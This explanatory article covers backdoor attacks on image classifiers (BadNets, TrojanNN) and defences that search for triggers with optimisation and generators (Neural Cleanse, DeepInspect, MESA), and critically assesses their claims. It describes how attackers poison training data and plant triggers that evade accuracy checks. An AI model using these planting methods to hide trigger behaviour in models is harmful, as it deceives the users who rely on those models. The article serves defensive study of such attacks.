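# Detecting planted backdoors in trained models with generative adversarial networks

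## Backdoors, generative adversarial networks and the first trigger search, up to early 2019

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the backdoor usually gives one label, the target class, to any image with the trigger, while other images get the labels that a model without the backdoor would give them. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

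Since 2019 several research groups have looked for backdoors with methods borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and a second network scores its output. Training uses these scores to improve the generator. To test a model for backdoors, the defender trains a generator to produce patterns that, when added to images, make the model assign them to a given class. If a much smaller pattern is enough for one class than for the others, the defender has reason to suspect that class is the backdoor's target.

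### From an image to a label

An image enters a classifier as a list of pixel values. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the standard arrangement: each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The last layer yields one number for each class. These numbers, the logits, can be of any size and sign, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. If s_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

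q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model's label is the first class.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights accordingly. The same calculation works for pixels, so anyone who has the weights (white-box access) can hold them fixed and compute how to alter an image to raise the probability of a chosen class. Someone with query-only access sees only the outputs and has to estimate these changes by trial.

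### How attackers plant a backdoor

Gu and colleagues considered a user who outsources training to another company or downloads a trained model and retrains it for a related task. The user does not fully trust the supplier and measures the model's accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. The supplier can do anything during training, as long as the model has the architecture the user requested and passes the accuracy check.

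In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the attacker picks some of the training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, changes the copies' labels to the target class, and trains on the enlarged set. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They tried all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored networks failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images. The attack still worked when the stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data. In another variant, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up.

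A second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor also partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. Accuracy after retraining was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, whereas a network retrained from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

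The user's accuracy check misses the backdoor because held-out images contain no triggers, and on images without triggers the tampered model behaves like a benign one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define a backdoored model G as one that agrees with a benign model F on every ordinary input and returns a result R, fixed in advance, on every input that has passed through the attacker's trigger function.

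BadNets needs the training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement with an attack often called TrojanNN, which starts from a trained model that anyone can download. The attacker first chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a logo, and a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly, in one illustration raising its value from 0.1 to 10. Because the trigger already activates part of the network, comparatively little retraining is needed to tie it to the target class.

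The attacker still needs images for the retraining, and Liu and colleagues obtained them by model inversion, synthesising inputs that the model confidently assigns to a class. For a face recogniser, they started with the average of many unrelated faces and changed its pixels until the model gave a high probability to the person they wanted. Most of the resulting pictures look nothing like that person, but they work for training. Smoothing away pixel noise raised accuracy on the original data from 69.7% to 71.4%. Each synthetic image is used twice in the retraining, once unaltered with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and given the target label.

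The attack added an average of 2.35% to the test error across five networks, one each for recognizing faces, speech, age and sentence attitude, and one for steering a car. Inputs from the original data that carried the trigger produced the attacker's output 96.58% of the time. An attacker can tamper with a published model in minutes to hours without seeing its training data. Defenders who lacked clean images later used model inversion too.

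### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the finished model but no training set to inspect for odd labels, because any poisoned images stayed with the attacker. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether a backdoor exists at all. Trying every possible pattern is infeasible. Even a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels in one fixed corner can take 256^16 forms, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the trigger may be larger, in colour, or somewhere else.

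In 2019, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) proposed a way to search for the trigger using only the model and some clean images. Later work calls this trigger inversion. Wang and colleagues had considered other signs of tampering and found them inadequate. For example, Liu and colleagues had suggested that a tampered model's ordinary mistakes might be skewed towards the target class, but this approach consistently failed on one of Wang and colleagues' own tampered models, a traffic-sign classifier.

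Any search for triggers has to account for the fact that networks without backdoors can be fooled too. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, computed from a model's gradients or by queries, that makes the model mislabel an image. It usually works on only one image. A trigger is a single pattern that works on many inputs because somebody trained the model to respond to it. However, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) showed that a single faint pattern can also change the labels that an untampered network gives to most natural images, and that such patterns carry over to networks of other designs. A pattern that works on many images is therefore not proof of a backdoor, and a test also has to measure how much of the image the pattern must change.

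### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern p holds colours for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and fixes how far the pattern covers the image there. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

(1 − m)x + mp

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. At m = 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a pattern of brightness 1.0 becomes 0.6. The attackers' own stamps in BadNets use only 0 and 1, but intermediate values let gradient descent move the mask gradually.

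The defender now supposes that some class t is the target and looks for the m and p that minimise

loss(t, f((1 − m)x + mp)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x, where f is the suspect model. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the stamped images receive label t. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the entries of the mask, and it penalises triggers that cover much of the image. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class t. The penalty counts area times opacity. A solid patch of 24 by 24 pixels costs 576, whereas a veil at 5% opacity over the whole of a 224 by 224 image costs about 2,509, so the search favours small solid patches over faint patterns spread across the picture.

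The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. For the true target class, the attacker's own trigger is one solution, so the smallest working mask should be no larger than that trigger. For any other class, the pattern has to overcome what the model has learned about the contents of every image, which should take a larger mask. This reasoning holds only if the attacker kept the trigger small and the optimiser comes close to the smallest possible mask.

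It also requires clean images. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the training set itself, which a buyer of a finished model may well not have. In an appendix, they used half of the test set instead, about 5,000 images for MNIST, and the method still separated tampered models from clean ones.

They tried the method on six tampered models, four made by the BadNets recipe and two that Liu and colleagues had supplied.

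| Tampered model | Classes | Attack success rate | Size of attacker's trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.90% | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.40% | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.20% | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.03% | 576 | 171.11 |
| Faces (TrojanNN, square) | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces (TrojanNN, watermark) | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.24 |

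In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. In the TrojanNN models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the original's size. It was a different pattern that caused the same misclassification, which is enough to flag the model but less useful for repairing it. Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer of the TrojanNN square model that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

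Retraining worked better. One pass of training on a small sample of the training data, with the recovered trigger added to a fifth of the sample and the correct labels kept, cut the original trigger's success rate to 6.70% or less in all six models.

### The outlier test

To decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues measure its distance from the median mask in units of the median absolute deviation. That unit comes from taking every class's distance from the median and then the median of those distances. A factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The resulting score is the anomaly index:

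anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

A class with an index above 2 counts as infected, provided its mask lies on the small side.

Suppose a model with ten classes has mask sizes of 12, 46, 48, 50, 51, 53, 54, 56, 58 and 60. The median is 52. The distances from it are 40, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their median is 4, which the factor scales to 5.93. The first class scores 40/5.93, or 6.7, so the test flags it. Using the mean and standard deviation would give that class a score of only 2.7, because a single extreme value inflates the standard deviation but hardly changes the median distance.

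Suppose the attacker used a larger trigger and the first class's mask has size 44 instead of 12. The median is still 52 and the median deviation still 4, so the class's score is 8/5.93, or 1.35. The test does not flag it, even though its mask is still the smallest of the ten. Given the other nine sizes, the test flags the first class only if its mask is smaller than about 40.

Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in a real model. They enlarged the white square on their traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, the test could no longer distinguish the infected class from the others. The largest trigger the test can detect depends on the size of the untouched classes' masks. It still detected triggers that covered 39% of the image on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on MNIST.

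With the original triggers, all six tampered models scored above 3 and all their clean counterparts scored below 2, but this is a small sample, and most of the triggers were a small white square in the corner. The test was less precise at identifying the infected class. On the tampered YouTube Face model, it flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would fall that far below the median by chance, so a fixed cutoff of 2 is loose for models with many classes.

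The test also assumes that most classes have no backdoor. On the traffic signs, with 43 classes, it became unreliable once more than eight classes had their own backdoors, because the infected classes widen the spread that the test measures against. When nine triggers targeted the same class, a single run recovered only one of them. GangSweep examined this weakness in 2020.

Li and colleagues also point out that a search for a pattern that works on all images can miss a backdoor that responds to its trigger only on images from one source class. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately. This worked in a trial on MNIST with one infected pair, but it multiplies the work by the number of classes.

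The trigger search was already slow, taking 14.6 seconds on a graphics card for one class of the YouTube Face model and 5.2 hours for the whole model. A full analysis of the TrojanNN models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping early and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of others.

### Generators as a way to search

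Neural Cleanse solves a separate optimisation problem for each class, and each solution is a single mask and pattern. With a generator, the optimisation instead trains the weights of a network, which can then turn random numbers into as many outputs as the user wants.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the standard way to train one. The generator G takes a vector of random noise z and outputs, say, an image. A second network, the discriminator D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. The two play a game over the value

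V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over real images x and the second over noise z. Training adjusts D to raise V, which means scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and adjusts G to lower it. The two updates alternate; in the original experiments D took one step and then G took one.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. If the generator reproduces the real data distribution, this output is 1/2 everywhere and V equals −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no other generator reaches that minimum. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, D rejects generated images with near certainty early in training, and log(1 − D(G(z))) then barely changes as G improves. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore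 trained G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Its slope is about a hundred times as steep at D = 0.01, and the game settles at the same point. They also warned that G can collapse, mapping many different noise vectors to the same image, which is a problem when searching for several triggers.

To search for triggers, a defender can use the suspect classifier in place of a GAN's discriminator. The probability of the suspected target class gives the generator the score it needs, one that responds smoothly to its output. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so it does not train against the generator, and the score alone does not keep the output small or natural-looking. The defender has to add a penalty, as Wang and colleagues did with |m|. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an earlier use of generators by attackers, to produce patterns that fool classifiers without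 backdoors on most images. Using a GAN to clean individual inputs at run time is a different task, closer to the image-correcting network in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) than to a test of the model.

A plain generator gives its user no say in what it produces. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, changed this by feeding a class label c to both networks, so that the value becomes

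V(D, G) = E[log D(x|c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z|c)))]

In a conditional GAN, the discriminator scores an image together with its label, so a flawless 3 labelled as a 7 counts against the generator. "Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets" tested this on MNIST, giving the generator 100 random numbers and a ten-entry label vector with a one for the wanted digit and zeros elsewhere. The trained network drew whichever digit the label specified. It scored 132 against the unconditional GAN's 225 on an estimate of how well the samples matched the test data (higher is better), and the paper presented the result as a proof of concept. The design is attractive to defenders because one network can cover every class of a suspect model, with the label specifying the class to attack. The detector DeepInspect adopted it in 2019.

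## DeepInspect, 2019: one generator for every class and no clean images

Neural Cleanse needs clean images, which the buyer of a model may not have, and it runs a separate search for every class, which is slow for large models. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector meant to solve both problems. The detector makes its own images by model inversion and trains one conditional generator to produce candidate triggers for all the classes.

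DeepInspect assumes that the defender knows the input dimensions, the number of classes and the confidence scores the model returns for any input. The attacker can add any kind and amount of poisoned data to the training set.

Like Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues look for a class that needs a much smaller trigger than the others, which is a sign of tampering.

### Making substitute images

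The first step uses an inversion method that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published in 2015. For each class t, gradient descent adjusts the pixels of an image x to minimise

c(x) = 1 − f(x; t) + AuxInfo(x)

where f(x; t) is the probability that the suspect model gives to class t. AuxInfo is an optional penalty for whatever the defender knows about real inputs, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Without the penalty, an image that the model assigns to class t with probability 0.9 costs 0.1.

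Liu and colleagues had used such images to plant a backdoor, while DeepInspect mainly uses them as backgrounds for candidate triggers. In their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues made five images per class, or 50 for a digit classifier and 13,110 for a face recogniser with 2,622 identities.

### Training the generator

The generator G takes a vector of random noise z and a class label t. Its output has the same shape as an image, and the defender adds it to an inverted image x. If D is the suspect model, the goal is

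D(x + G(z, t)) = t

Neural Cleanse replaces pixels through a mask, whereas DeepInspect adds values to them. The two methods give the same result for a white square in the corner of an MNIST digit, where the pixels underneath are always dark. On a photograph, the amount needed to turn a pixel white depends on its original brightness, so a fixed addition matches the attacker's stamp exactly only if the program caps values at the maximum brightness.

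During training, Chen and colleagues pick the target class t at random, so a single set of weights learns to produce triggers for every class. Three terms make up the loss. The first is the cross-entropy with t as the correct label:

L_trigger = E[−log q_t(x + G(z, t))]

Here q_t is the probability that the suspect model assigns to class t, and the average is over the inverted images. Reducing this term produces triggers that make the model predict class t.

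The second term resembles the loss of an ordinary GAN:

L_GAN = E[(D_prob(x + G(z, t)) − 1)²]

Chen and colleagues include it so that D cannot distinguish the altered image from the original.

The third term limits the size of the trigger:

L_pert = E[max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − θ)]

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the trigger's entries, and θ is a threshold that the defender chooses. With θ at 20, a trigger of size 35 has a penalty of 15 and a trigger of size 18 has a penalty of zero. Below the threshold, nothing pushes the generator towards a smaller trigger. The choice of θ also affects the outlier test, because DeepInspect compares this same penalty between classes. If θ were so high that every class had a working trigger below it, all the classes would score zero and the test could not identify the infected one.

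The full loss is

L = L_trigger + γ₁ L_GAN + γ₂ L_pert

and Chen and colleagues choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers succeed at least 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that training a full-size generator for images of 224 by 224 pixels was too computationally demanding and unstable, so they trained an auto-encoder on the inverted images. An auto-encoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. They placed the decoder between the generator and the suspect model, so that the generator only had to produce a code. This reduces the computation needed for training, but it restricts the search to patterns the decoder can produce, and the decoder was trained only on inverted images.

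### The classifier in the discriminator's place

Chen and colleagues describe the setup as a conditional GAN with the suspect model as its fixed discriminator. Unlike the discriminator in the original GAN of Goodfellow and colleagues, the suspect model is not trained against the generator, and the defender has no real triggers to give it as examples. Training is therefore ordinary loss minimisation, and the proof that a GAN's generator ends up reproducing the real data does not apply.

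This makes the second loss term hard to interpret. A classifier of digits or faces has no output for "real", and Chen and colleagues do not define D_prob. If it is the probability of the target class, the term is redundant with L_trigger, since both are smallest when that probability is 1. Its effect would also be small, since at a probability of 0.1 the slope of L_GAN is 1.8, compared with 10 for L_trigger. If D_prob is instead the model's highest class probability, the term only penalises images that the model classifies with low confidence. Neither reading makes the term a measure of whether an altered image looks genuine.

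A later re-implementation suggests that the "real or fake" term is dispensable. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a software platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, and describes DeepInspect as following Neural Cleanse's procedure with a generative network supplying the candidate triggers. The *model_inspection* documentation for trojanvision, the platform's image package, gives DeepInspect's default settings as gamma_1 = 0.0 and gamma_2 = 0.02. If these are the γ₁ and γ₂ of the original loss, as the names suggest, the package leaves out the "real or fake" term unless the user switches it on.

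Chen and colleagues also say that the generator learns the probability distribution of the triggers, but the loss doesn't require this. For a given class, a generator that ignores the noise and always outputs the single best trigger has a loss at least as low as one that produces varied triggers. The test can work without this variety because it needs only one small trigger per class. A defender who wants to find every pattern that sets off the backdoor needs a different objective, and another group proposed one, called MESA, later in 2019.

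### Comparing the classes

After generating triggers for every class, DeepInspect looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Chen and colleagues use a one-sided version of Neural Cleanse's median-deviation test. They keep only the classes whose triggers are smaller than the median and estimate the spread from those classes' distances to the median, again scaled by 1.4826. Dividing a class's distance by this spread gives its deviation factor, which is used like Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. A class with a factor above 2 is a suspected target.

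The one-sided version helps when some classes need very large triggers. Suppose ten classes have trigger sizes of 12, 46, 48, 50, 51, 53, 70, 90, 110 and 130. The median is 52. Neural Cleanse's test uses all ten distances from that median. The median distance is 12, so the first class scores 2.25, barely over the cutoff. The one-sided test uses only the five classes below the median, whose distances are 40, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The median distance is then 4, and the first class scores 6.7.

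The drawback is that the test estimates the spread from half as many classes. In a ten-class model that leaves five, and the infected class may be one of them.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five tampered models and their clean counterparts. They planted the backdoors in the digit and traffic-sign models with the BadNets method, and in the others with the TrojanNN method. They ran each detection experiment ten times and reported averages. The table also shows the effect of patching, their repair procedure.

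| Tampered model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Attack success rate | Deviation factor | Success rate after patching | Deviation factor after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 4 × 4 pixels | 100.0% | 3.59 | 7.4% | 1.56 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 4 × 4 pixels | 98.9% | 3.15 | 8.8% | 1.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 40 × 40 pixels | 98.3% | 3.82 | 9.4% | 1.67 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 7% of the image | 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.7% | 1.79 |
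| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 7% of the image | 97.4% | 6.68 | 8.9% | 1.82 |

All five tampered models scored above 2 and all the clean ones scored below it, so the test made no errors. But five models are too few to establish an error rate, because a test that misses 45% of tampered models would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty. Running the test ten times on the same model shows how much the random start of training affects the score, but it does not add models to the sample. An average above 2 can also include single runs that fell below it.

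Chen and colleagues compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse on more tampered models, varying the size of the attacker's white square on the traffic signs. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor at 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels, and its score tended to fall as the square grew. DeepInspect detected the backdoor at every size. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on MNIST.

However, Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same inverted images that DeepInspect used. That is a fair comparison for a defender who has no other images, but Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for clean data, with which it had detected squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on traffic signs. At least the miss at 12 by 12 may therefore be due to the inverted images rather than the search. When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods with clean data, they found comparable detection performance but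 gave no figures. Their experiments support DeepInspect as the better choice for a defender without clean images, but don't show that it detects backdoors better when clean images are available.

In another experiment on MNIST, one trigger had several target classes. Chen and colleagues labeled each stamped training image with a digit picked at random from a set of three, five or seven. They counted the attack as successful if the model's answer was any digit in the set, and the success rate was above 98%. Neural Cleanse, again run on inverted images, missed all three models. DeepInspect flagged the models with three and five targets but missed the one with seven.

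The detection at five targets is surprising. If all five had equally small triggers, they would be the five classes below the median, and each would score about 0.67. A target can score above 2 only if it lies about three times as far from the median as the middle one of the five. So the targets' triggers must have differed considerably in size, possibly because the random labels left some targets more closely tied to the trigger than others. With seven of the ten classes infected, the median is itself an infected class, so an outlier test has little chance of detecting the backdoor. Chen and colleagues suggest changing L_trigger so that the generator can target several classes at once.

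### Running time

The speed comparison ran on one graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Neural Cleanse was faster than DeepInspect on the small models, 1.7 times as fast on MNIST and 1.2 times as fast on the traffic signs. DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast on the ResNet-18 and 9.7 times as fast on the face recognisers. These times include inverting the model, which both methods needed here, and training the auto-encoder.

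The pattern fits the design, because Neural Cleanse's work grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the generator needs a fixed amount of computation that saves time only when many classes share it. Chen and colleagues also used the auto-encoder only for the large models, so the speedup there comes from both sharing and compression, and the comparison does not separate the two. They argue that Neural Cleanse cannot use an auto-encoder because it searches for a mask and a pattern separately.

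### Patching the model

The trained generator can also help repair a model. Chen and colleagues added generated triggers for the infected class to 15% of the inverted images and kept the correct labels. They then retrained the model for ten passes on these images together with the inverted set. The attack success rate fell from 97.4–100% to 7.4–9.7%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by up to a percentage point on three models and fell by less than a point on the two face recognisers. The attack success rate could fall to about 3% when clean data replaced the inverted images.

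After patching, every deviation factor was below 2, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are safe to deploy. That conclusion is too strong, because the attacker's trigger still works on roughly one image in eleven, and someone who can try several times will often succeed. The second inspection is also a weak check, since the patch trained the model to resist the kind of trigger that DeepInspect's generator produces. We would expect a low score even if the attacker's own trigger still worked. The measured success rates are better evidence, but a real defender cannot measure them without the attacker's trigger.

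### Is DeepInspect black-box?

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect the first black-box backdoor detector. They argue that it can recover triggers without information about the model's internals, and that a third party could offer the test as a service by only querying the model through its programming interface (API).

The training procedure contradicts this. Updating the generator by gradient descent requires computing how the loss changes with each of the generator's weights. This depends on how the trigger changes with each weight, which the defender can compute from the generator alone, and on how the suspect model's output changes with each pixel, which requires passing gradients back through the suspect model's layers. Model inversion by gradient descent also requires these gradients through the suspect model.

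A customer with only API access could estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one input value slightly, querying the model again and noting the change in its scores. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes about 150,000 queries. At one image per step, 10,000 training steps would take 1.5 billion queries. An MNIST digit needs only 784 queries per gradient, which is more feasible. For large images, the customer could reduce the count by varying the entries of the auto-encoder's code instead of the pixels, but Chen and colleagues do not propose any procedure of this kind.

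In 2021, two groups objected to calling DeepInspect black-box. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, observed that DeepInspect uses the term to mean having no clean dataset, but still requires the model's gradients. Their own detector, B3D, needs only queries to the model. At each step it tries 50 random variations of the mask and 50 of the pattern, then uses the resulting losses to estimate which way to move. This is rougher than finite differences but takes far less computation. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, likewise wrote that DeepInspect needs the network's parameters to train its generator and so is not, strictly speaking, black-box.

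Later usage mostly matches theirs. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) defines black-box access as being able to run a model on any input without being able to alter or differentiate it, and names AEVA and B3D as the detectors that work under the same restrictions as its own. By that definition, DeepInspect is a white-box method that needs no clean reference data. Needing white-box access doesn't matter to someone who has downloaded the model's weights, but it rules out the inspection service over an API that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

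### What a cutoff of 2 means

The second doubtful claim is about false alarms. Chen and colleagues say a cutoff of 2 gives the test a significance level of 0.05 if trigger sizes are normally distributed. A reader could take this to mean that the test wrongly flags 5% of clean models.

That reading is wrong for two reasons. First, about 4.6% of values from a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but DeepInspect looks only for small triggers, so only the 2.3% on the low side count. Second, and more importantly, this is the rate for one class, and the test flags a model if any of its classes falls below the cutoff. The following table is arithmetic, not a result from the paper, and assumes that a clean model's class scores are independent and normally distributed.

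| Classes | Classes flagged in a clean model, on average | Chance of at least one flag | Cutoff for a 5% chance | Reported score of the tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.59 |
| 43 | 0.98 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| 1,000 | 23 | almost 100% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| 2,622 | 60 | almost 100% | 4.11 | 6.91 and 6.68 |

If trigger sizes were independent and normally distributed, a clean model with 1,000 classes would pass the test about once in ten billion times. But every clean model that Chen and colleagues tested passed, including the large ones. The trigger sizes in those models therefore can't have fit this assumption, so the calculation doesn't support the 5% figure.

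The actual false-alarm rate depends on how the trigger sizes are distributed. If they were spread evenly between two limits, the smallest in a model with many classes would score only about 1.35, and the test would never flag a clean model. The generator may well produce a spread like this, because one network makes all the triggers and the same size penalty applies to each. Chen and colleagues found that the uninfected classes' sizes were less scattered than with Neural Cleanse. But the spread depends on the model and the training settings, and a defender could learn the false-alarm rate only by running the test on many clean models. Raising the cutoff to the values in the table would be the cautious choice, but the test would then narrowly miss the tampered ResNet-18.

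Pang and colleagues repeat DeepInspect's misreading when they write that a class with an anomaly index above 2 typically has a more than 95% chance of being an anomaly. The 95% is actually the share of ordinary classes that score within the cutoff. In the tampered YouTube Face model, for instance, only one of the classes that Neural Cleanse flagged was infected.

### The follow-up of 2022

Huili Chen and Farinaz Koushanfar, two of DeepInspect's creators, published another paper on backdoor detection with other colleagues in 2022. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) credits DeepInspect with good detection and a shorter running time than earlier work, but criticizes it because the running time "increases significantly for large models". Speed on large models had been one of DeepInspect's main selling points in 2019. Both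 claims can be true, since a method can be nearly ten times as fast as Neural Cleanse and still take too long. The 2022 paper still describes DeepInspect as black-box.

Zhang and colleagues' new method has no generator and uses only the model's outputs. In preliminary tests, they had noticed that a trigger's size and colour mattered, but its exact shape and rotation hardly did, so they approximate every polygon-shaped trigger by a square. The program picks a random colour, stamps squares of nine sizes on clean example images at a few fixed positions, and counts how often the model confidently changes its answer. If the count passes a limit, the model is suspect; otherwise, the program tries another colour. A second stage applies five Instagram-style filters to the images to find backdoors triggered by a change in the whole picture's appearance.

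One random colour exposed 54% of the poisoned models. Four independent colours would expose about 96%, and Zhang and colleagues stopped there because further rounds mainly added false alarms. They also tested the method on models from TrojAI, a public collection in which half the models contain backdoors. Across 288 of these, a poisoned model had a 0.90 chance of scoring higher than a clean one, compared with 0.91 for ABS, a white-box detector. The run took 372,120 seconds, about 22 minutes per model, for models with 5 to 25 classes.

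The new method does meet the strict definition of black-box, but unlike DeepInspect it needs clean images, of which the collection supplied 10 or 20 per class. It also searches only for squares of a single colour and for filters on a known list, whereas DeepInspect's generator can in principle produce any pattern. Zhang and colleagues did not run DeepInspect on the same models, so their results do not show how much better or worse the simpler search detects backdoors.

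## MESA, 2019: recovering the whole range of working triggers

Finding one small trigger for a class is enough to flag a backdoored model but may not be enough to repair it. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) traced this problem to the range of triggers that inversion recovers when it is run many times on the same model. Their model classified CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and had a backdoor with a 3 by 3 pixel trigger. Runs with different random starting values recovered different triggers. These triggers formed a continuous region in the space of all 3 by 3 patterns, and many of them had a higher attack success rate than the attacker's original trigger.

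Qiao and colleagues concluded that a model generalises from the trigger in its training data, so a range of patterns can activate the backdoor. They call this range the valid trigger distribution, and it includes the attacker's trigger. Retraining the model to ignore a different trigger from the range may leave the attacker's working, so they set out to recover the entire distribution.

### Learning a distribution without samples

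GANs and variational autoencoders, another common kind of generative model, learn from real examples. But a defender has no real triggers to train on, and even the attacker has only one. The defender can only add a given pattern to clean images and measure its attack success rate, and there are far too many patterns to try them all.

Qiao and colleagues' method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), uses this measurement to train generators. Let F(x) be the attack success rate of a trigger x. The defender picks several thresholds β between 0 and 1, and each defines the set of triggers with F(x) > β. The sets are nested. For example, a trigger that succeeds 85% of the time belongs to the sets for 0.5 and 0.8 but not to the set for 0.9. For each threshold, MESA trains a separate generator to cover the whole set as evenly as possible.

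The loss for one generator G is

L = max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α Î

where z is random noise, Î is an estimate of how varied the generator's triggers are, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With β at 0.8, a trigger with a success rate of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.2 and a trigger at 0.85 has none. Once the triggers pass the threshold, only the second term still matters, and it makes the generator spread out over other triggers that pass too.

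A success rate is a count, so it has no useful gradient. During training, Qiao and colleagues replace F with the probability the model assigns to the target class, averaged over a batch of stamped images. Because the gradients pass through the suspect model, MESA is a white-box method, like DeepInspect.

### Measuring variety through the noise

The usual measure of variety is entropy. It is zero for a generator that always outputs the same trigger, and among all distributions on a given set, the uniform one has the highest. Computing it directly for a network's outputs is impractical, so MESA uses the mutual information between the noise Z and the trigger X:

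I(X; Z) = h(X) − h(X|Z)

Here h(X) is the entropy of the triggers and h(X|Z) is the entropy that remains once the noise is known. The noise is the generator's only source of randomness, so it determines the trigger and no entropy should remain. If four equally likely noise values produce four different triggers, both the entropy and the mutual information are 2 bits. If all four produce the same trigger, both are zero.

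Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, had shown how to estimate this quantity with a second neural network, the statistics network T, which gives a score to each pair of a trigger and a noise vector. For any T,

I(X; Z) ≥ E[T(x, z)] − log E[exp T(x, z′)]

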